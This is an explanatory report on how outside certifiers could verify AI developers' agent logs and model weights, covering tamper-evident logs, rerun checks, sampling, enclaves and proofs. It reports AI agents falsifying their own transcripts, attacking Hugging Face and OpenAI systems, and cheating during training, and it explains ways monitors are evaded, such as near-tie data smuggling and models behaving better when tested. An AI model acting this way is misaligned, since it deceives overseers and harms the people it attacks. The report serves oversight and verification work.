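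The largest working system of this kind protects websites. A browser trusts a site because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google's sites. Certificate Transparency, created in response to this risk of false certificates, consists of public logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees, that operators can only add to. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. A log's operator can prove that the log contains a given certificate and that today's tree includes all of yesterday's.

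A dishonest log operator can still show different histories to different readers or present an old version as the current one. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain that detecting either requires someone other than the operator, such as readers who compare what they received or independent witnesses. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one.

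An AI developer could send the root of its log to several witnesses every minute. The root is a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the log's contents, so even a rival developer could serve as a witness. The certifier would then get the root from the witnesses and check the developer's records against it.

Under Certificate Transparency, the major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with a signed promise from the logs to include it. This makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless, whereas an AI agent works just as well without being logged. A developer could create a similar incentive by making its network gateway block any action that has no receipt from the log. Corde, a system built by Shiina and colleagues, does this for private user data, which can leave the protected machine only after the log has recorded its contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it.

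### Recording events before anyone can change them

An agent's transcript usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one popular harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The harness kept a hash chain over these records, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the records were already false when the harness wrote them and had not changed since.

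Harnesses also lose records when nobody intends to hide them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects a reply in which the model requests several actions at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing actions of this kind in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved transcripts showed the gaps.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better sealing can't reveal an action the developer never logged. Suppose an agent takes two permitted actions in one case, and in another it also takes a forbidden action that the developer doesn't log. The logs, the signatures and the fingerprints held by witnesses are identical in both cases, so no method that relies only on them can distinguish the two. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and publication on a blockchain,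 acknowledges this limit by listing completeness as a non-goal.

A second recorder helps if neither the agent nor the harness can write to it. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points that a harness can't avoid, logging all messages to and from the model at one, and every process that started and every file that changed at the other. They then compared this ledger with the transcript, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the transcript as a fabrication or a rewrite. In 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarm on the unaltered transcripts.

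AI models that read only the transcripts did much worse. In an earlier set of runs, one caught 49 percent of the alterations. Another caught 85 percent, but it also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered transcripts.

Both the message log and the process log are necessary. In one experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the transcript, so the message log contained the false results too. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because a failed test ends with a different exit code from a passing one.

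A certifier can trust the ledger only as much as they trust whoever operates it. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against copies kept by the model's provider, and all 708 calls matched exactly. A certifier examining OpenAI's agents would have no such independent copy, because OpenAI both runs the agents and provides the model. Dai and colleagues also checked sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could verify without trusting the framework.

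Within a company, the recorder should be run by a team not involved in the tests, on machines where the agents have no accounts. It should accept new entries but no edits, and any administrator access should require two people. Sending the root to outside witnesses every minute would leave a dishonest employee little time to rewrite anything.

Log entries often wait briefly in memory before anything seals them, and an AI agent or other intruder that takes over the machine in that time can alter them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger that seals each event inside the operating system as it occurs and immediately replaces the key. An intruder that gains control a moment later cannot forge the entries that show how it got in.

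Loggers can also lose records when a machine is overloaded. In seven stress tests, an earlier tamper-evident system lost between 31 and 98 percent of its log data, while Nitro lost at most about 2 percent. Overload can easily happen during an incident, as it did in July when the agents' traffic took down OpenAI's package server. A gap in the log at such a time is weak evidence of a cover-up, but a developer could also delete records and blame the overload. Numbering every event before it enters the queue would at least show how many are missing.

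None of this protects against a developer whose staff work together to deceive the certifier. Protecting against that requires recording on equipment the developer doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The taps would hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. Passive splitters in the optical fiber would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a chip the other supplied. The developer would store the traffic and produce any part of it on request.

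Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. It would work only if all traffic leaving the building passed through the tapped cables. It would also miss traffic that stayed inside, which may include the agents' attack on OpenAI's own cloud systems on July 19. An escaped agent that opened its own encrypted connection would have no reason to save the key, so the developer would be unable to explain that part of its traffic. The certifier would then know which traffic to investigate.

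### Rerunning the model to find false entries

A certifier that suspects someone has edited a model's logged output can run the same model on the same input and compare the two outputs. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. A common sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed. Someone who has the weights, the input, the settings and the seed should therefore be able to predict every token.

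*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could have one server log every input, output and seed, and a separate server recheck a random selection. Rechecking is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the text, because the checking server can process a whole logged text at once instead of token by token.

In practice, honest reruns don't match perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order varies with the type of AI chip and how many other requests it is handling. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, which may change all the later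 text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

Checking each token against the logged text before it, with the same seed, avoids most of this drift. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens then matched exactly. For the rest, they measured how far the logged token scored below the one the rerun selected. A tiny gap suggests rounding, and a large one suggests that something else produced the text. Averaging these gaps over about 300 tokens separated a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one of three models, a small change in the randomness setting was hard to detect when the honest comparison runs came from different kinds of chips.

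*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports the honest error rate on four open models. Between 0.40 and 1.75 percent of tokens failed to match. Because a response contains many tokens, between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses had at least one mismatch. A certifier who treated any mismatch as proof of tampering would often accuse an honest developer.

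Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead look for responses with mismatches where the model had a clear favorite, since rounding rarely explains those. They estimate how often such responses occur in honest use, then add up the evidence across responses. The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, as long as the prompts and equipment stay like those used for calibration. It took a median of 6 to 14 responses to catch a simulated attacker who was smuggling data out through word choices. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict itself to near-ties, and on one model the method never caught this attacker within 250 responses.

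Neither group tested forged transcripts, but their results give some idea of how well the method would detect them. Karvonen and colleagues could detect text generated with the wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. A passage that an employee wrote by hand should look at least as unusual, so a forged page would probably be detected. A single changed word might go undetected, because a transcript of a million tokens could contain thousands of mismatches even without tampering.

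A perfect match shows that the model would produce this text from this input and seed, but not that this was the run that took place on July 11. A developer could run an agent 50 times and log the one run in which it behaved well, and every token in the log would still match. Numbering all runs in advance and deriving each seed from the run's number would make this harder, because the developer would have to account for the other 49 runs.

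Recording a model's internal states along with its text doesn't help much here. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run it through the real model and record genuine internal states.

A rerun is also the wrong test for false entries that an agent wrote itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The model did generate those words, so a rerun may reproduce them. A rerun may also miss false results from a tool, because the model receives them as input. A certifier can catch both kinds of false entry only with a separate log of what the computer did.

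Exact matching may become practical. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes its V4 model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Any mismatch on identical hardware with complete settings would then need an explanation, though the certifier would still need access to the model.

### How many records to check

A certifier rarely has time to check everything. If a share *p* of the records is forged and the certifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one forgery is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Setting this to 95 percent gives

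*k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

About 7 percent of the transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry contained falsified entries. At that rate, checking 42 randomly chosen transcripts gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one forgery, if every check recognizes a forgery when it is there. If the checks catch only 49 percent of forgeries, as the AI reader did, about twice as many checks are needed.

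| Share of records forged | Checks needed if each recognizes every forgery | Checks needed if each recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

False alarms also add work. If 1 percent of honest records fail the check, 2,995 checks will flag about 30 honest records and about three forged ones. The certifier needs a slower, more reliable second test for the records that fail, and must allow time for it.

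The formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. A certifier would have to check 1,235 of 1,300 transcripts, or 95 percent, to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single forgery, so it should check every transcript in a set that small. For a large log, the certifier would do better to check everything from the hours and systems around the alarm and sample the rest.

The developer has to commit to the complete log before anyone draws the sample. If it can predict which records the certifier will choose, it can falsify only the others. To prevent this, the certifier can draw the sample using a public random number generated after the commitment, such as a lottery result.

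### Matching against other people's logs

To find missing entries, a certifier has to start from events that someone else recorded and look for them in the developer's logs. The outside investigators at OpenAI did something similar when they traced 100 messages from the agents' message board, although OpenAI had supplied both the board and the transcripts. A victim's log, such as Hugging Face's record of more than 17,000 events, is a better starting point.

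Suppose the certifier picks 100 of those events at random and finds every one in the developer's records. If a share *m* of all such events were missing, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *m* is 2.95 percent. The certifier can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 3 percent of the events are missing. If one of the 100 can't be found, the limit rises to about 4.7 percent.

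Three percent of 17,000 events is about 500, which could include every event that matters. A computer can do the matching, so a certifier with the full outside log should try to match all of it and sample only the events that people have to compare by hand.

The inference also applies only to events that the outside party could see, so a perfect match with Hugging Face's log would provide no evidence about an agent that attacked a different company. The 100 events also have to be reasonably independent. If they all came from one agent in one busy minute, a match would show only that the developer had kept that agent's transcript. Sampling across agents and days would be better.

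A developer that has seen the outside log can supply the records that match it and withhold the rest. This is a danger when a victim publishes its findings early or works with the developer on a joint timeline, as Hugging Face did. The certifier should obtain the developer's committed root before the developer learns which outside events the certifier will use.

Loose matching can also falsely reassure the certifier. If the certifier accepts any developer record within a minute of an outside event, a busy log will contain a match for almost anything. Dai and colleagues tested for this by comparing each of 199 unaltered transcripts with the ledger from a different run, and their method correctly flagged all 199. A certifier can run a similar test by shifting the outside log by a day and checking that the matches disappear.

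An unmatched event doesn't always mean that the developer hid something. In Zhao's example, a mail server shows four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the unmatched message "undecidable" and name the record that would settle the question, here one showing which program sent it. One authenticated violation disproves a claim that every action followed the rules, but proving the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation.

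Cloud providers' billing records can also reveal computing that is missing from the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center accounts for enough of its chips' time to show that too little remains for a forbidden project. If a cloud company billed a developer for 10,000 chip-hours and the logs account for only 9,200, the developer has to explain the other 800. This check could expose a hidden training run, but it would rarely expose a single misbehaving agent, which might use less computing time than the ordinary error in the accounts.

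### Systems that exist and what they cost

Tamper-evident logging takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports recording about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core. At that speed, recording all 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board would take about 27 seconds.

Making sure that a record survives a crash takes longer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured a logger that returns a signed receipt for each decision. A receipt took 0.14 milliseconds when the record was still in temporary memory and 16 milliseconds when the logger waited until the record was written to disk. In the slower mode, one machine handled about 240 records a second. If the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had each acted once every five seconds, they would have produced about 140 records a second, which is below that limit.

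| System | Measured cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | About 0.02 milliseconds per event | Events that never reach it |
| Signed receipts (Beshane) | 0.14 milliseconds, or 16 if the record must survive a crash; 97 to seal 100,000 records in a Merkle tree | Requests that bypass it or that the operator drops before sealing |
| Corde (Shiina and colleagues) | Tasks take 0.44% longer | Leaks through hidden channels such as timing |
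| Second recorder (Dai and colleagues) | Storage of 2.78 times the size of the transcripts | The content of a run's last tool result |

All four are research systems or small software packages. As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have announced that it sends fingerprints of its internal agents' logs to an outside witness. A developer gains little from such a system until someone doubts its records, and a complete, unalterable log could be used against it in court. Cost can't explain the lack of announcements.

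Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of overseeing AI systems in use, including monitoring and verification. Fifteen can already be done with commercial technology, assuming the company cooperates. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a company that had the resources of a state and was determined to defeat them.

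## Examining model weights that stay with the developer

A certifier has to run a model to find out whether it would repeat the behavior recorded in the logs, but no sensible developer will hand over a copy of its weights for this. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recall that Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

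The weights therefore stay with the developer, and without taking a copy, the certifier must determine whether this is the model involved in the event and whether it behaves as alleged.

### Whether it is the right model

Two checkpoints from the same training run can behave very differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took checkpoints from one OpenAI run and taught each that its grader and its developer wanted different things. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the grader 87 percent of the time and an earlier one 40 percent, according to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. A developer could therefore badly mislead a certifier even by offering a genuine checkpoint from the right run.

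A hash commitment prevents this if someone outside the company received the fingerprint before or during the event. If the developer first publishes the fingerprint afterwards, a match shows only that the examined file is the one it fingerprinted. The developer could have picked a better-behaved checkpoint, or retrained the model for a week, before taking the fingerprint.

Even an early fingerprint proves only that the file existed, not that the developer's machines were running it on the night in question. To establish that, the certifier needs a log entry made at the time that records the fingerprint of the weights loaded for each run. The certifier can test the entry by rerunning part of the transcript on the model the developer offers and comparing the tokens. A substantially different model should fail this test, although two checkpoints saved an hour apart might be hard to distinguish.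 If nobody recorded a fingerprint in time, this comparison is probably the best remaining evidence of which model ran, but it works only if the transcript is genuine.

Developers routinely compress models to run on cheaper machines, which changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith. They should register the compressed versions too.

### Whether it behaves as alleged

A model can respond differently each time, so one clean run proves little. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox in one run out of 20, the certifier needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once.

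The setting matters as much as the number of runs. The model behind the Hugging Face attack might never cheat in a simplified test with solvable tasks, so a certifier should rebuild the original setting as closely as it can from disk copies of the servers the agents accessed. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

A run in which the model misbehaves makes the allegation more plausible. A series of runs without misbehavior is weaker evidence against it, because the certifier may have left out whatever provoked the alleged behavior.

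### Supervised and remote access

The weights stay with the developer under both supervised and remote access. Examiners with supervised access work at the developer's site, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. With remote access, they send queries from their own offices to the developer's servers, which return answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that both arrangements can support even the deepest kinds of examination.

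Remote access is quicker to set up and lets many examiners work at once, but they can't see which model is answering. Ansari lists lying about a model's identity as one way a company that runs a model could defeat oversight. The developer can usually read the examiners' questions, so it could recognize a test and send the questions to a safer model.

On site, examiners can watch staff fingerprint the stored file and load it, and they can ask the engineers about anything odd. This makes it harder to substitute a different file, but the developer's software still controls what the examiners see on screen. They should therefore bring their own fingerprinting program and insist on a freshly installed machine. Once they have watched the right file load, they could seal the machine and run the long series of tests remotely.

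Developers have reason to worry about both arrangements. Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of different kinds of access in a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest, because an intruder could use it to plant hidden behavior or remove safeguards. Plain queries are among the least risky, but they still carry a medium risk of theft, since someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation. The report recommends logging every session, setting accounts to expire automatically, and using machines that block exports. Google supported the project. The report doesn't cover access by regulators, so its advice fits invited examiners better than ones the developer has to admit.

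### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access to a model and the information that comes with it. Hurel and colleagues adopt these levels.

| Access level | What examiners can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning; try other checkpoints and versions without safety training; switch off filters | The model can do what it did in the test; they are likely to find only obvious problems |
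| 2: grey-box | Also see the probability of each token, change the sampling settings, and retrain a copy on their own examples | A more accurate estimate of how often the model does something, and whether retraining reveals a hidden ability |
| 3: white-box | Also read and alter the model's internal calculations; see full internal test reports and details of the training data | Whether there are signs inside the model of deception, sandbagging or planted behavior |

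Level 1 may be enough for a simple loss-of-control trigger, as long as the examiners know which model they are querying. If a saboteur may have altered the model, the examiners need level 3, because planted behavior may appear only in response to one particular phrase. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding such behavior. They wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026, but they considered level 2 clearly within reach.

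Time limits what examiners can learn at any level. The European Union's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that fail. A certifier with five days would have to bring tests it had already written and tried on the developer's earlier models.

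### How much assurance an examination gives

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that describe how far outsiders can rely on a conclusion about a whole company, so white-box access to one model may still provide little assurance.

| Assurance level | Time and estimated cost | Example of a conclusion | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
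| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules for this release | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years of continuous access; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised chips or monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
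| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At level 2, auditors would build a statistical signature of the model they examined and check that the model in use has the same signature. At level 4, they would make unannounced inspections and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

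Even the lowest level takes longer than five days, but within five days a certifier might answer a narrow question with high confidence, such as whether the checkpoint with a particular fingerprint fails a particular test.

### An attested test, step by step

Secure enclaves are designed for narrow questions of this kind. An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. The chip also derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer put in it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

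A test for a certifier could go as follows:

1. The developer and the certifier agree on the software, and one of them starts it in an enclave.
2. The chip fingerprints each layer of software as it loads and signs the fingerprints. It includes a random number that the certifier has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. Each side compares the signed fingerprints with the ones it expects. It can work these out by building the software from the public source code.
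4. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the certifier sends in its questions and test code. Both encrypt their material so that only the enclave can open it.
5. The enclave fingerprints the weights, and the certifier compares this with the fingerprint that the developer registered before the event.
6. The enclave runs the test. It releases only the agreed result and a signed statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the weights, code and questions.
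7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory keys.

The result should be short, perhaps a single score, because test code that could release large files could also smuggle out the weights.

The signed statement helps convince people who weren't at the test. A foreign government can check the signature instead of taking the examiners' word, though it still has to decide whether the test was good.

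Both sides may want to hide some of their code. The developer's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the certifier may not want to reveal how it grades answers. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. None of the approved functions can send data out of the enclave, so each side can accept code it can't read.

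### A university prototype

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge using Amazon's enclaves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on general knowledge, summarizing and toxic replies, using 500 prompts for each.

The test was very slow because the enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

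| | In the enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because of the slower processor. At 1.84 tokens a second, the model would need more than six days to write a million-token transcript. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the cost to about five times that of the GPU alone.

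The model also had to be compressed to fit in memory, which probably explains much of its lower score. Compression would be a serious problem for a certifier, because the compressed model is not the one involved in the event. In the design, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the original model's fingerprint to the compressed model's. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

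Another part of the design would help identify the model. After the test, users can talk to the model inside an enclave, which signs each answer together with the fingerprints of the model and the prompt. If a developer ran its internal agents this way, each transcript would come with evidence of which weights produced it. No leading developer appears to do this.

### The AVERI and Google DeepMind pilot

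In August 2026, Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage leads, published the results of a similar test on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that AVERI could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts.

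The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

The software came from OpenMined, a nonprofit that had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the earlier trial used only public material, including GPT-2, an old, very small model. In the new pilot, both sides had confidential material to protect.

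According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but the partners published no safety score. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the model, although they can judge the method.

Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's measurements, put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, so a certifier would need to complete both before any alarm.

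The pilot also required more trust in Google than the full design would:

- Google could not run Gemini entirely on open-source functions without a great deal of engineering, so some of its code escaped both inspection and the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

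Google therefore developed the model, owned the machine and checked the evidence. That was acceptable in a pilot between cooperating partners who wanted to keep test questions out of future training data, but it would not be acceptable to a certifier who suspected the developer of cheating.

The model was also small enough to fit on a single GPU and had been on the market for about a year. A trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of at least 25 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is larger clusters of linked enclaves.

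Testing an agent would be even harder. Both projects tested a model's answers to prompts, but an agent needs tools and servers to act on. To recreate the Hugging Face incident, a certifier would have to load a copy of the package server and a mock target into the enclave, and all of that software would need review. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its own test software, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the chip takes the fingerprints when the software loads, so catching later changes would require extra monitoring.

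### When the developer owns the machine

The main weakness of enclaves is physical tampering. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the enclave protections of leading chipmakers. The chipmakers generally replied that their products don't claim to resist this kind of attack. Most cloud customers can accept that risk because a thief would have to get into a guarded data center, but in a trigger case the suspect may own the data center.

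A dishonest developer already has the weights, so it wouldn't need to steal them. It could read the certifier's questions and prepare the model for them. Worse, it might obtain a signing key and produce a valid-looking statement about a test that never took place.

A machine's owner may be able to use the physical attacks to compromise its enclave without the chipmaker's help. Trask and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they describe an enclave as safe unless the owner and the chipmaker conspire.

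Software updates fix some flaws. The signed report includes the version of the chip's internal software, so a certifier can reject a machine that is out of date. But an update may not fix a hardware weakness, and nobody can write an update for a flaw they don't know about.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers. A forger would then have to break every enclave. But the weights would be less secure, because breaking one would be enough to leak them.

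A more direct answer is to move the hardware to a site with guards and cameras, run by a university, a national laboratory or an unrelated cloud company. The developer would then have to trust the host not to tamper with the machine and steal the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but lists building them among the problems still to solve.

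For a single company, a locked room at the developer's own site might be enough. The certifier would buy the machines, so the developer couldn't tamper with them beforehand. Both sides would seal the room and watch it, so the developer would never be alone with the machines. No network cable would leave the room, and the developer would keep or destroy the disks after the test, so the weights would never leave the building. A trillion-parameter model would require at least four servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, which the certifier should buy well before an emergency.

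Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around hardware-based checks until research advances considerably. Until then, a certifier should treat an attested result from a developer's own machine as useful evidence, but still compare it with logs and testimony.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust anyone's machine. The developer registers a fingerprint of the weights, usually a special kind of fingerprint suited to these proofs. The developer can later prove that the weights with this fingerprint produce a given output from a given input, without revealing anything else about them.

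The developer's software rewrites the model's arithmetic as a huge set of equations and expresses those as polynomials. The verifier tests the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation fails the test at almost every point. If *d* is one million and the verifier chooses among 2^61 points, a false calculation has less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

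The obstacle is the time these proofs take. Schnabl and colleagues call them orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo published zkLLM, which took just under 15 minutes on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes.

At that speed, proving a transcript of a million tokens would take about five days. If the work grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need more than a year. Many GPUs could share the work, and proving has probably become faster since 2024, but it is still far too slow for an emergency.

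Proving only the suspicious page would save little work, because an agent's next word depends on everything it has read so far. A proof about page 900, for example, also has to cover the 899 pages before it.

These proofs also use whole numbers instead of a model's usual rounded decimals, so the proved output can differ from the logged one where the model gave two words nearly equal scores. A proof about one input can't show how the model behaves on others.

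### Proofs of training history

A certifier may also need to know how a model developed during training, because misbehavior may appear partway through and be hard to see by the end. OpenAI reported in August that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* points out that the terms of the outside inquiry excluded how the behavior arose in training. Apollo Research had argued in July that outsiders should examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

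Outsiders can examine only what the developer shows them. A proof of training history would show that the final weights came from the stated data and procedure.

The method that needs less computation is proof of learning. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends their fingerprints to an outside witness. It also records the data, their order and the random numbers it used. The verifier later picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks that the result is close to the saved one. Rounding prevents an exact match, so the verifier has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Researchers have built false training histories that pass such checks, and Baker and colleagues still list detecting them as an open problem.

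Repeating even a small part of a frontier training run is expensive. Repeating a thousandth of a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^23 operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 70,000 hours, and 1,000 such GPUs would need just under three days. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $200,000. The verifier would also need access to the training data, which many developers guard almost as closely as the weights.

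A zero-knowledge proof could cover every training step without revealing the data. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps.

Zero-knowledge proofs and proofs of training history are not usable on a frontier model in an emergency. A certifier with a few days would do better to supervise the loading of a fingerprinted checkpoint onto machines in a sealed room and then run an attested test there.

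| Method | What it proves | What the certifier must trust | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint comparison | The file is the one that the developer registered | That the registration came before or during the event; a log linking the file to the event | Under an hour | Negligible |
| Remote queries | Some model gave these answers | The developer, about which model is answering | Days for prepared tests; 20 business days for a fuller evaluation | $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest assurance level |
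| Supervised access | Examiners saw the model behave this way | The developer's machine, unless the certifier supplies one; others must trust the examiners | Days to weeks | Staff, travel and computing; about $1 million or more as part of a moderate-assurance audit |
| Attested test on the developer's machine | Known software ran the fingerprinted weights and produced this result | The chipmaker, the developer and any code that nobody inspected | Minutes to days, after legal and code review | Under 5% extra computing with a GPU enclave, by NVIDIA's figures; about 48 times the GPU cost in the Cambridge prototype |
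| Attested test in a sealed room or at a neutral site | The same | The chipmaker, whoever guards the site, and any uninspected code | The same, if the site is ready | The same, plus at least four GPU servers for a trillion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | The fingerprinted weights turn this input into this output | The mathematics and the proof software | 15 minutes for 2,000 tokens and 13 billion parameters (2024) | Impractical for a frontier model |
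| Proof of learning | Sampled training steps lead from one checkpoint to the next | That nobody designed the data or code to fool the check | About three days on 1,000 GPUs to repeat 0.1% of a large run | About $200,000 for that sample |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step followed the stated procedure | The mathematics, the proof software and the registered data | 15 minutes per step for 10 million parameters (2024) | Impractical for a frontier model |

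## Answering trade-secret objections

A sealed room can keep a model's weights in the building, but examiners will still remember what they read there. An inquiry into why a model misbehaved often leads to how the developer trained it, and a training method that was very expensive to discover may take only a sentence to explain. Developers therefore have reasonable grounds to object, and a certifier that dismisses their objections will find few companies willing to sign an agreement.

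### What a developer could lose

Much of what a leading developer knows is valuable only while its rivals don't know it. When xAI sued over a California disclosure law, it called its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A training method that took a hundred failed experiments to find is valuable for the same reason, since a rival that learns it can skip the failures. A model's raw reasoning is sensitive because a rival can train its own model to imitate it.

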